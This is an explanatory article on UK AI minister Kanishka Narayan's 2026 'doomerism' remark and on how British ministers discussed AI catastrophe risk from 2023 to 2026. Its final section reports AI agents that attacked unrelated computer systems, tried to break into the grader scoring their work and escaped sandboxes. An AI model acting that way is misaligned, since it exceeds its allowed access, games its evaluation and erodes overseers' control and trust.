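# The UK AI minister's complaint of too much AI "doomerism" in Westminster

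## The minister's remark and its setting

In autumn 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for Artificial Intelligence, complained of too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster (Parliament, the government, and the advisers, campaigners and journalists around them). Doomerism is a usually disparaging word for the view that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, even human extinction. The complaint became public on 1 October in PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Narayan contrasted doomerism with "boomerism", enthusiasm for AI that overlooks its risks, and said the government must find a middle ground.

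Very little of the remark is on record. PoliticsHome put the two isms in quotation marks in its headline and summary line, but "too much" and "middle ground" are its paraphrase. Those lines don't include the occasion for the remark, an example of a doomer or a reason why doomerism was a problem. No other outlet seems to have reported the words, so readers can only infer what he meant from his other statements in those weeks.

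Narayan made the remark in October, after a month of alarm about AI. In September, employees of the AI company Anthropic had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, and more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, a request the government turned down, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). On 23 September, Narayan had written to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that AI's opportunities and risks "deserve serious scrutiny and informed public debate" (Narayan, 2026). Eleven days after the remark, he gave a speech on AI and national security, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). By 2 December he had suggested that he was himself worried about human extinction, according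 to *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026).

### Narayan and his office

Narayan's background is in finance and technology. Born in Bihar, India, he moved to Cardiff at 12, won a scholarship to Eton and read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. He worked as a civil servant until 2016, then spent three years at the investment bank Lazard. After that, he took an MBA at Stanford while working with the venture capital firm Atomico, and joined Clocktower, which invests in financial technology. Alongside this work, he advised Labour's front bench on technology policy. Most of these details come from Transformer's profile *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, published soon after he first took on the AI brief.

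According to the profile, the minister was certainly no "doomer" but knew the arguments about AI safety and understood the stakes. At a summit in late 2024, he had told researchers and policy-makers to discuss catastrophic and lesser risks together, in a "yes, and" way. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Transformer that he and the minister had discussed misuse and loss of control over models.

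Transformer disclosed that its primary funder was Open Philanthropy, a major funder of organisations working on AI risk, and that Narayan's head of office was a former fellow there. The outlet is therefore close to the people others call doomers, and its praise for Narayan's grasp of the subject comes from a friendly source. Its judgement that he did not share the most pessimistic conclusions probably deserves more weight, because it had no obvious reason to invent a disagreement between him and them.

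Narayan won the seat of Vale of Glamorgan, in south Wales, in July 2024. According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, he became a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 September 2025 and Minister of State on 20 July 2026. He came across as an enthusiast in the junior post. The parliamentary magazine The House ran its interview with him under the quotation "We Want To Go Further And Faster" (Crowther, *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*).

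The promotion came as Burnham abolished DSIT, the department founded in February 2023 that had been responsible for AI policy. Most of its work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds, while other departments took over online safety and digital matters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). Narayan, whose junior brief had covered both AI and online safety, lost online safety but became the first AI minister to attend cabinet. He does not run a department, but holds a joint post in Reynolds's department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister.

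The minister's official duties are divided between the business side and the Cabinet Office. His business duties include AI Growth Zones (areas the government picks out for data centres), semiconductors and the spread of AI through the economy. His Cabinet Office duties include AI strategy, adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests models for danger. He is therefore responsible both for promoting AI and for the institute that looks for its dangers, which gives him good reason to want a middle ground, whatever his private opinions.

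Opinions differed on whether the new arrangement gave AI more weight. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* found considerable uncertainty in the technology sector about the loss of DSIT. In September, Burnham said the cabinet seat had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI inside government (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Narayan's own statements on taking the post were mixed, though he did not mention extinction in either. He warned that nations had "a narrow window" in which to shape AI before it shaped them, a phrase the Carnegie Endowment (2026) picked up in its advice to the new government. He also wrote of "real risks", which a professor of AI policy took to mean jobs and the pace of change in the University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026).

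### The terms of the argument

Superintelligence, sometimes called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that would far surpass human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Ministers have been cautious about when it might arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. The exchange is on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings. In a written answer on 3 December 2025, Narayan acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" and said the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

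One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement, and those successors do the same. Progress then no longer depends on the speed of human researchers. When Byrne questioned Burnham in November, he argued that companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI without humans in the loop, and that this created a new risk of loss of control (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

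Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen with systems well short of superintelligence, and campaigners are not the only people who worry about it. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a debate in January 2026 by citing a warning from the head of the security service MI5 about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

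An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in 2002. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A politician can therefore be very frightened of AI-assisted weapons and still deny that AI is an existential risk.

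The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that studies such dangers by testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

The most familiar argument for existential risk joins these ideas in a chain: somebody builds superintelligence, people lose control of it, and the loss is fatal or irreversible. To get the probability of the whole, one multiplies the probability of the first step by that of the second given the first, and so on. Small differences of temperament then become large differences of conclusion. A person who gives each of the three steps 80 per cent arrives at about 51 per cent, and a person who gives each 30 per cent arrives at less than 3. (Neither figure is the full risk, because there may be other routes to disaster, such as a loss of control over many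 weaker systems.)

Narayan seems to have had this kind of chain in mind at the Labour Party conference, a few days before the PoliticsHome report. He said that one had to take worried people in the laboratories seriously, but that the "logical loops" needed to make the matter existential were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

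### Where "doomer" comes from

In the 2000s the word "doomer" circulated in online forums about peak oil, the idea that oil production would soon decline and take industrial society down with it. Members who expected collapse were called doomers, and some willingly used the name for themselves. Around 2018 an internet meme portrayed the doomer as a bleak young man who has given up on the future. People arguing about climate change used the word too, and it became common in arguments about AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A related term, "p(doom)", is a half-joking shorthand for the probability that a person gives to an AI catastrophe.

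"Doomerism" was already a rather hostile term when Narayan used it. *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) presents AI doomerism as an authoritarian politics that turned thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Critics on another side use the label "TESCREAL", which the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023, according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026). It is an acronym for seven overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they see behind Silicon Valley's ideas about the future. Both labels draw attention to the kind of person who fears an AI catastrophe and don't address whether the fear is justified.

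That is one reason people resent being called doomers. Another is that the word suggests fatalism, when most people given the label are campaigning for treaties, testing or bans, which would make little sense if they thought the end was certain. Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is a horrifying figure, but it is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive. "Doomer" groups him with people who think extinction is all but inevitable. Some critics of the pessimists try to be more precise. Pinker's (2026) essay in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* treats "AI safety" and "AI doom" as different things.

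"Boomerism" has much less history. The usual word for that attitude is boosterism, and others were already worried about it. At a House of Commons hearing on 8 July 2026, the committee's chair asked Narayan about a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was acutely concerned about "unfettered tech boosterism" on an American model. After the 2025 Labour conference, a Morning Star writer had complained that the party's leaders were climbing aboard "the tech bros' bus", and cited an event with an "AI-boosting title" at which Narayan appeared.

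### Odds, attention and tone

"Too much doomerism" could mean that people in Westminster overestimate the likelihood of catastrophe, that they spend too much time on it compared with other matters, or that the tone of the discussion itself does damage. Each claim needs different evidence, and the minister could be right about one and wrong about another.

Some writers go much further than Narayan did on the odds of AI destroying humanity. The technology critic Brian Merchant says flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race (Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*), and the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that it could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry (Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*). Narayan's line about logical loops is a milder claim of the same type. If anything can settle the question, it is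 evidence about how capable the systems are, how fast they are improving and how well people can control them, not who tells the story or why.

The complaint about attention looks more modest. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes UK legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm, such as effects on mental health and a false intelligence report that could have escalated into war. A minister could believe in the future danger and still want more time spent on present harm. But this complaint is hard to separate from the question of how likely catastrophe is. If the chance of extinction within ten years were one in ten, hardly anything on the parliamentary timetable could matter more, unless Britain were powerless to affect it. The complaint also assumes that Westminster is preoccupied with AI doom, a description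 not everyone there would recognise. *The silent coup* (Dunn, April 2026) describes a government so captured by enthusiasm for AI that text written by a language model had ended up in an act of Parliament.

Narayan's predecessor, Feryal Clark, complained about tone. In UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025), she accused the previous Conservative government of spending "far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios" and so turning the public against the technology. Such talk could have that effect even if the scenarios were realistic. Whether the effect is bad depends on one's aims. Merchant, who thinks the extinction story is false, expects that it may help the movement against the big technology companies, which he would see as a benefit.

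Narayan seems to have shared Clark's concern. Transformer reported that voters' attitudes to AI were broadly negative, and insiders told the outlet that he was keen to address the problem. On the day of the PoliticsHome report, he was also dealing with government guidance that discouraged civil servants from using AI, as Koopman (2026) describes in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*. The guidance had told officials to use AI only when necessary, choose smaller models and keep their prompts to a minimum. He had it changed because it did not reflect ministers' ambitions for adoption. Its reasons for limiting use were energy consumption and cost, not catastrophic risk.

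## How ministers spoke of AI danger, 2023 to summer 2026

Ministers had been making similar complaints for more than three years before PoliticsHome reported Narayan's. The earliest followed a June 2023 television interview with Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was advising Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on a new AI taskforce.

### Alarm and reassurance in 2023

Clifford spoke to TalkTV on 5 June, the week after hundreds of AI experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to headlines, he warned that AI could "kill many humans" within two years. The longer account in LBC's *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) shows that he described two dangers. The first was that people would use AI to make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He thought the models of 2025 could help to kill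 "many humans" in this way, but "not all humans". The second danger, which he took to be the signatories' concern, would come only with an intelligence greater than our own. Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said it was "not zero".

The next day Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, told an industry conference that people who talked only about a "rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing, such as mapping proteins for medical research. He said that a dystopia and a utopia were both possible. Clifford, the adviser, complained on Twitter that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to LBC's *AI has potential to create ‘dystopia or utopia’, minister says* (2023).

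The "middle ground" also has a precedent from that month. In *We can't base artificial intelligence laws off of the risks*, Boyd-Wallis complained that "doomsaying" was feeding demands for action and asked for a "middle-ground" of flexible rules. He cited a survey in which only 14 per cent of MPs would put growth and innovation ahead of the safety of citizens and society. This is some evidence that Westminster was cautious, though few politicians would want to tell a pollster that growth matters more than people's safety.

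Labour, then in opposition, wanted to go further than the government. Its digital spokeswoman, Lucy Powell, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced models, and gave medicines and nuclear power as examples of how licensing might work, according to The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*.

In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (26 October 2023), Sunak discussed the risks of weapons, terrorism and crime, then the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity lost control of a superintelligence. He quoted the experts' statement on extinction, but immediately added that this was not something to lose sleep over, that he did not want to be "alarmist", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious and many of the developers were themselves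 giving the warning.

He proposed research, and announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, so that companies were no longer "marking their own homework". He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought the name "Dr Doom" suited the Prime Minister at certain points. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported complaints from experts that he was still paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm that AI was already doing. Yet extinction and loss of control took up only a few sentences of Sunak's speech, in which he also looked forward to fusion power, new dementia treatments and faster paperwork for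 benefits tribunals.

Sunak's AI minister, Viscount Camrose, was more reassuring. In PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*, he said that AI was not all "doom and gloom" and that policymakers should act on "measurable, observable evidence" instead of regulating whenever they worried something might happen. He compared public anxiety about AI to fears about genetically modified crops a generation earlier, which in his view had led to needless restrictions on foods that turned out much safer than people had thought.

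The crops are a fair example of fear doing harm, but they don't prove that fear of AI is equally mistaken. Camrose's rule also suits some dangers better than others. Officials can count cases of a chatbot giving bad medical advice and write regulations in response, but evidence that people had permanently lost control of an AI system would come too late to use.

### What the Bletchley Park summit agreed

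Sunak's AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, but did not use the word "extinction". The signatories gave misuse and problems of control as the likely sources of harm, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

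The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in response, while accepting that countries might take different approaches. They set no limits on what companies could build.

Ten countries, the European Union and the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, met in a smaller group on the second day to discuss testing. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), they accepted that developers and governments should assess the risks of new models before and after release. China was not in the group. Clifford, who had represented Sunak in the preparations, explained why on 8 November at a hearing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that Chinese and western AI companies served separate markets, and that such intrusive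 testing required countries with a history of security co-operation.

Clifford also told the MPs why governments should be involved in testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no serious competitor at the time. With rivals in the market, it would be under pressure to hurry. Private companies also lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats. He said the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing before they released their next models, but in the published statement the participants only "recognised the importance" of collaborating.

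His other achievements were a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a promise of two more summits. Like Camrose, he told his audience that AI was "not a doom and gloom story". He also refused to separate long-term from short-term risks, and counted unfair bias as a safety risk along with bioweapons.

Ministers regarded voluntary testing as temporary. In evidence to MPs after the summit, the government said it was "obvious that every nation will eventually have to legislate", according to a House of Commons transcript. It was waiting because a law took about a year to pass, while the next models were due within six months.

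### The Lords committee on exaggerated fears

Three months after the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee said concerns about existential risk were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

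Their main argument was that this preoccupation could cause Britain to miss the economic opportunity, fall behind its competitors and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. They also worried about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The chair, Baroness Stowell, warned in ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’ over safety* that predictions of an apocalypse, some of them from technology firms, could lead ministers to adopt policies that shut out open-source developers and smaller companies. Her warning is a good reason to check who gains from a proposed rule, but it has little bearing on whether the predictions are true.

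The committee put the nearest dangers first. It expected AI to make existing crimes easier and cheaper to commit, and asked for faster work on cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. It also wanted better protection against discrimination and misuse of personal data. It thought a catastrophe, meaning more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, was unlikely within three years, but would not rule one out. It was troubled that nobody had agreed on the warning signs, and called this an "intelligence blind spot".

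The committee can be quoted against the doomers, but it also asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. Its members were sceptical about extinction, yet they wanted stricter regulation than Sunak did, who had quoted the extinction statement in a speech. The committee had also set out to examine only the next three years, up to early 2027, so it was always likely to rank near-term crime above extinction.

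The report's first chapter, "The Goldilocks problem", is an early attempt to find Narayan's middle ground. The members cited the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of each motor car with a flag, as an example of regulating too soon. Their example of regulating too late was the seatbelt, which was invented in 1885 but not compulsory for British drivers until 1983.

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had taken power. Lord Vallance, replying for the new government, said it was probably the only debate he would ever take part in that featured exaflops, Eeyore and Tigger (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Eeyore presumably stood for AI doomers and Tigger for AI boomers.

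### Labour's promised bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. The promised regulation was milder than Powell's licences, but it would have given ministers legal power over companies whose co-operation had been voluntary under Sunak. Two years later, the government had still not introduced a bill.

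The government's emphasis had changed by January 2025, when it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, published by the defence and security think tank RUSI, described the plan as a move away from AI security and towards economic growth as the guiding principle of AI policy. A Labour source told Crowther that Number 10 had instructed cabinet ministers to go "all in" on AI in their departments.

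In February the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They had dropped some of the milder harms on Sunak's list and kept the severe ones, so the change of remit was a step back towards talk of catastrophe. The Lords committee had asked for more attention to both bias and immediate security threats, and the new remit met only the second request.

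The following month Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, told UKTN that the Conservatives had talked too much about doomsday. She said that whenever the last government communicated about AI, the front pages carried the "scariest stuff" and too little about practical uses. She credited her predecessors with founding the institute, but thought that even this had drawn attention only to hypothetical outcomes of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all kinds of intellectual work).

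Clark was probably right about the front pages, but her charge was less fair as a description of what the Conservatives had said. Scully and Camrose had made much the same complaint, and Sunak had surrounded his one passage on extinction with reassurance. When a minister mentions extinction, newspapers will print that part, whatever else is in the speech. A government that wanted calmer headlines would have to stop mentioning it, and Labour's ministers mostly did. In a written answer that July, republished by Parallel Parliament, Clark was "hugely optimistic" about AI but acknowledged that it "could lead to serious security risks".

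### Narayan as a junior minister

Narayan took over the brief in September 2025 and focused first on the public's distrust of AI. In her interview with him, Crowther cited polling in which 39 per cent of UK adults regarded AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. He wanted Britain to be the world's best "adoption nation", which was impossible if people refused to use the technology. He said the whole project depended on whether the government could "win the argument and the storytelling". He hoped to move the debate from whether people were for or against AI to what they gave up and what they got in return, for instance in diagnosing Parkinson's disease.

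The AI bill was then due in 2026. Insiders told Crowther that it would probably deal only with the most extreme risks, the same ones Clark had accused the Conservatives of dwelling on. The government was playing down these dangers in public, but they remained the likely subject of its only planned law on AI.

MPs pressed Narayan on the bill in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on 10 December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had secured the debate, and Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces his opening speech. He promised "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world", and thanked the campaign group PauseAI for its help. To support the last of these, he quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent, and the 2023 statement on extinction. He also described tests in which models had deceived people, and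 complained that a sandwich was subject to more regulation than an AI company. Other speakers avoided this kind of language but shared some of the worry. The Labour MP Sarah Russell said that one did not have to be "a catastrophist or conspiracy theorist" to be troubled by systems that nobody fully understood.

Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, asked whether the government would commit to an AI bill, when the bill would come, and whether it would require companies to have their frontier models evaluated before release. Narayan replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), that the government did not speculate on legislation. He believed that regulators should deal with "the vast majority of AI" at the point of use, where the risk arises and action is most practical. The AI Security Institute had by then tested more than 30 frontier models, and the companies used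 its findings to strengthen their safeguards. Narayan did not mention extinction, although Mohamed had opened the debate with it.

Under point-of-use regulation, the law that applies to an AI system depends on how the system is used. Equality and data protection law already apply to a bank that uses AI to decide who gets credit, and competition law covers companies that use algorithms to fix prices. This approach spares the government from writing a general law about a technology with thousands of uses, and it is sensible for most of them. It is poorly suited to the danger Mohamed fears, because a system that escaped its developers' control might do so inside the laboratory, before any bank or hospital had used it and before any of the laws on Narayan's list applied. Narayan's phrase "the vast majority" left room for exceptions, but he did not say what they were.

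Two months later, in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, Narayan (2026) told a friendlier audience of London's AI entrepreneurs that the central question for start-ups and for politics was whether people would wield technology or be wielded by it. He took the idea from William Morris, the Victorian designer, who had wanted the machine to be the craftsman's servant. Two of his examples were fears. He accused Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, of "stripping human dignity", and he raised the loss of jobs.

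His remedy was for Britain to own more technology, which he said a country had to do before it could influence it. He offered founders a £500 million Sovereign AI unit and more than £1 billion of public computing power, and hoped to name a British "trillion-dollar founder" within five years. He mentioned the AI Security Institute as a maker of free software for testing models, but did not mention catastrophe. The omission is notable, even at a party for founders, because he had chosen human control of machines as his theme.

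Mohamed tried again in the Commons on 20 May 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) lists his question). According to Westminster Brief's record, he cited warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats". He asked whether voluntary commitments through the AI Security Institute were insufficient, and what the government would do to introduce enforceable international standards.

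Narayan pointed to existing law in his answer. Regulations applied to AI at the point of use, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers the power to bring unregulated chatbots under its rules on illegal content. He also cited "some voluntary requirements on top of that". None of this dealt with existential risk, and he did not take up the suggestion of international standards.

Dodds then said that the institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and that even Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, now wanted compulsory vetting. Narayan said that some of those images were already illegal and that conversations on further policy were continuing. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI bill was, he told her that the government had delivered 75 per cent of its action plan on AI opportunities,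 which is a growth strategy rather than legislation.

His position hardly changed from December to May. When asked about catastrophe, he pointed to existing law and the institute, and would neither promise a bill nor rule one out. He also avoided estimating how likely a catastrophe was.

### "A pretty low-probability scenario"

He did so on 8 July 2026, at a hearing for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Keir Starmer was about to leave office as Prime Minister. The hearing had mostly been about productivity and jobs when Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether it was satisfactory that the AI Security Institute had no legal power to make companies hand over their models before release.

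Narayan's defence of the voluntary system was the fullest he had given. He said he cared about the outcome, and wanted Britain to be the best place in the world for checking models before release. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained access to unreleased models by law. Britain, he said, was the only other country that could examine the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in advance, and it did so without a law. He said the companies gave the institute access because it was good at its work. He argued that anyone who wanted to replace a working system had to show that the alternative would do better, though he was "not at all ruling out" a statute at some point.

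This is a serious argument, but its weak point is the assumption that a law would replace co-operation. Parliament could leave the present arrangement alone and add a duty not to withdraw from it. Narayan gave no example of a company that had threatened to leave if Britain legislated. He had reason to be nervous, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American owner. But he also called the country's access "very tenuous", which is a reason not to rely on goodwill.

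Maynard doubted that the access was as good as the minister claimed. He said the institute had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee more detail. The chair, Liam Byrne, had mentioned earlier that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. A British statute would probably not have prevented that delay.

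Maynard then read out a warning from *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report to which the institute had contributed, that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". Maynard asked what a proportionate response would be. Narayan pointed out that the warning belonged to one of several scenarios, and called existential risk "a pretty low-probability scenario". But he said he took it "very seriously", because the impact would be so high that even a low probability deserved attention.

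Narayan's reasoning was nearly the same as Sunak's in 2023. Both men thought disaster unlikely but serious enough to justify action, and both relied mainly on a public body that tests models with the companies' consent. Sunak had raised extinction unprompted, on camera, while Narayan discussed it when an opposition MP read him his own department's words. Neither gave a number, and "pretty low" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, which would justify very different policies.

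Sunak had hoped to make sure that AI systems were safe before their release, but Narayan thought that trying to stop dangerous models was not a promising route. When Maynard said that Britain could not prevent their release, Narayan agreed and added that it could not stop capable models from China either, which were spreading freely. He said the country had to prepare for "resilience and hardness against these risks, rather than total containment", and that the public conversation had to change accordingly. He called the risks "the single most important set of risks for our country", but he and Maynard had by then been discussing cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control together, so it is not clear how much of the remark applied to extinction.

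At the end of the session Byrne gave each minister a minute to advise the next Prime Minister on how to harness AI for good. Narayan, whom Burnham promoted twelve days later, recommended building chips in Britain, spreading the industry across the country and securing its AI capability for national security. He named the AI Security Institute as one of four public bodies that showed what a Labour state could do.

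## September 2026: company warnings and the call for a ban

In July, Narayan had called existential risk "a pretty low-probability scenario" without giving a number. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act on human goals and values), put the chance that AI would kill every human being within ten years at more than one in ten. By the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, Bill Gates had talked about a billion deaths, OpenAI had paused training for the second time in five weeks, and a Labour MP had introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence. PoliticsHome's summary does not connect Narayan's complaint to any of these events, but he almost certainly knew about them.

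### What the agents did

Much of the alarm went back to an incident in July. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a test in a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a fuller account in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described a swarm of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacking computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He said they also tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored their work.

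The incident hurt nobody, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal. But he worried that a more capable swarm that disregarded its instructions in the same way could have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their own systems had also carried out hacks, though Amodei described the other incidents in the industry as less severe.

Breese also cites later reports that agents from American AI companies attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The Australian target was in public health. The Canadian case was an attempt on a government website, and was based on a research firm's claim that Reuters did not report until 1 October. The extent of the harm from these intrusions is less clear than in the Hugging Face case.

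After another escape, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause ended on the day PoliticsHome published Narayan's complaint. A Fortune headline that Ahmed's readers would have seen beside his report on Narayan described agents getting out of a secure "sandbox", a sealed-off computing environment, for a second time. OpenAI had announced an earlier two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

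These incidents are evidence for part of the case about loss of control. The agents acted outside their instructions, and at OpenAI the barriers meant to contain them failed more than once. But the company could still stop its systems, and did. The summer's events provide little evidence about the later steps of the argument, that a far more capable system would try to kill people and would succeed. Someone who already thought those steps improbable could accept all of these reports and still think so.

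### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He resigned on Tuesday 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Ahmed, one of Coxon's posts had 175 million views by the end of the month.

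In his most quoted line, Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers who chose measured words for the press told him in private that they were afraid. Outsiders can't check those conversations. He also described the outcome as possible within a short period, about four years, but gave no probability.

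*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He said people at Anthropic knew the stakes and raced anyway, while many at OpenAI had not fully grasped them.

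Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, more than twice as long as Coxon's period. Ahmed conflated the two in Fortune, writing that Coxon had warned of extinction in the next decade. Hubinger evidently did not spread his 10 per cent risk evenly over the ten years, which would be slightly more than 1 per cent a year, since he called the risk from existing models low. He was worried about later systems that might improve themselves, so most of the risk must fall in the years after they arrive. A minister could agree with him completely and still think that today's models are unlikely to end the world.

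Hubinger's estimate covers only human extinction. It does not include an AI catastrophe that killed half of humanity or left the survivors permanently under the control of machines, so his figure for catastrophe in general is presumably higher. Maxwell summarised the danger as existing "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger did not include that condition in his post. His figure, as written, already allows for whatever safeguards he expects people to build.

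Hubinger published no calculation with his estimate. The BBC pointed out that he also did not spell out how AI would kill everyone, in a report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that people hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment lead and take it for an expert estimate. He argued that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. He also endorsed the engineer Bryan Cantrill's complaint that it was irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear.

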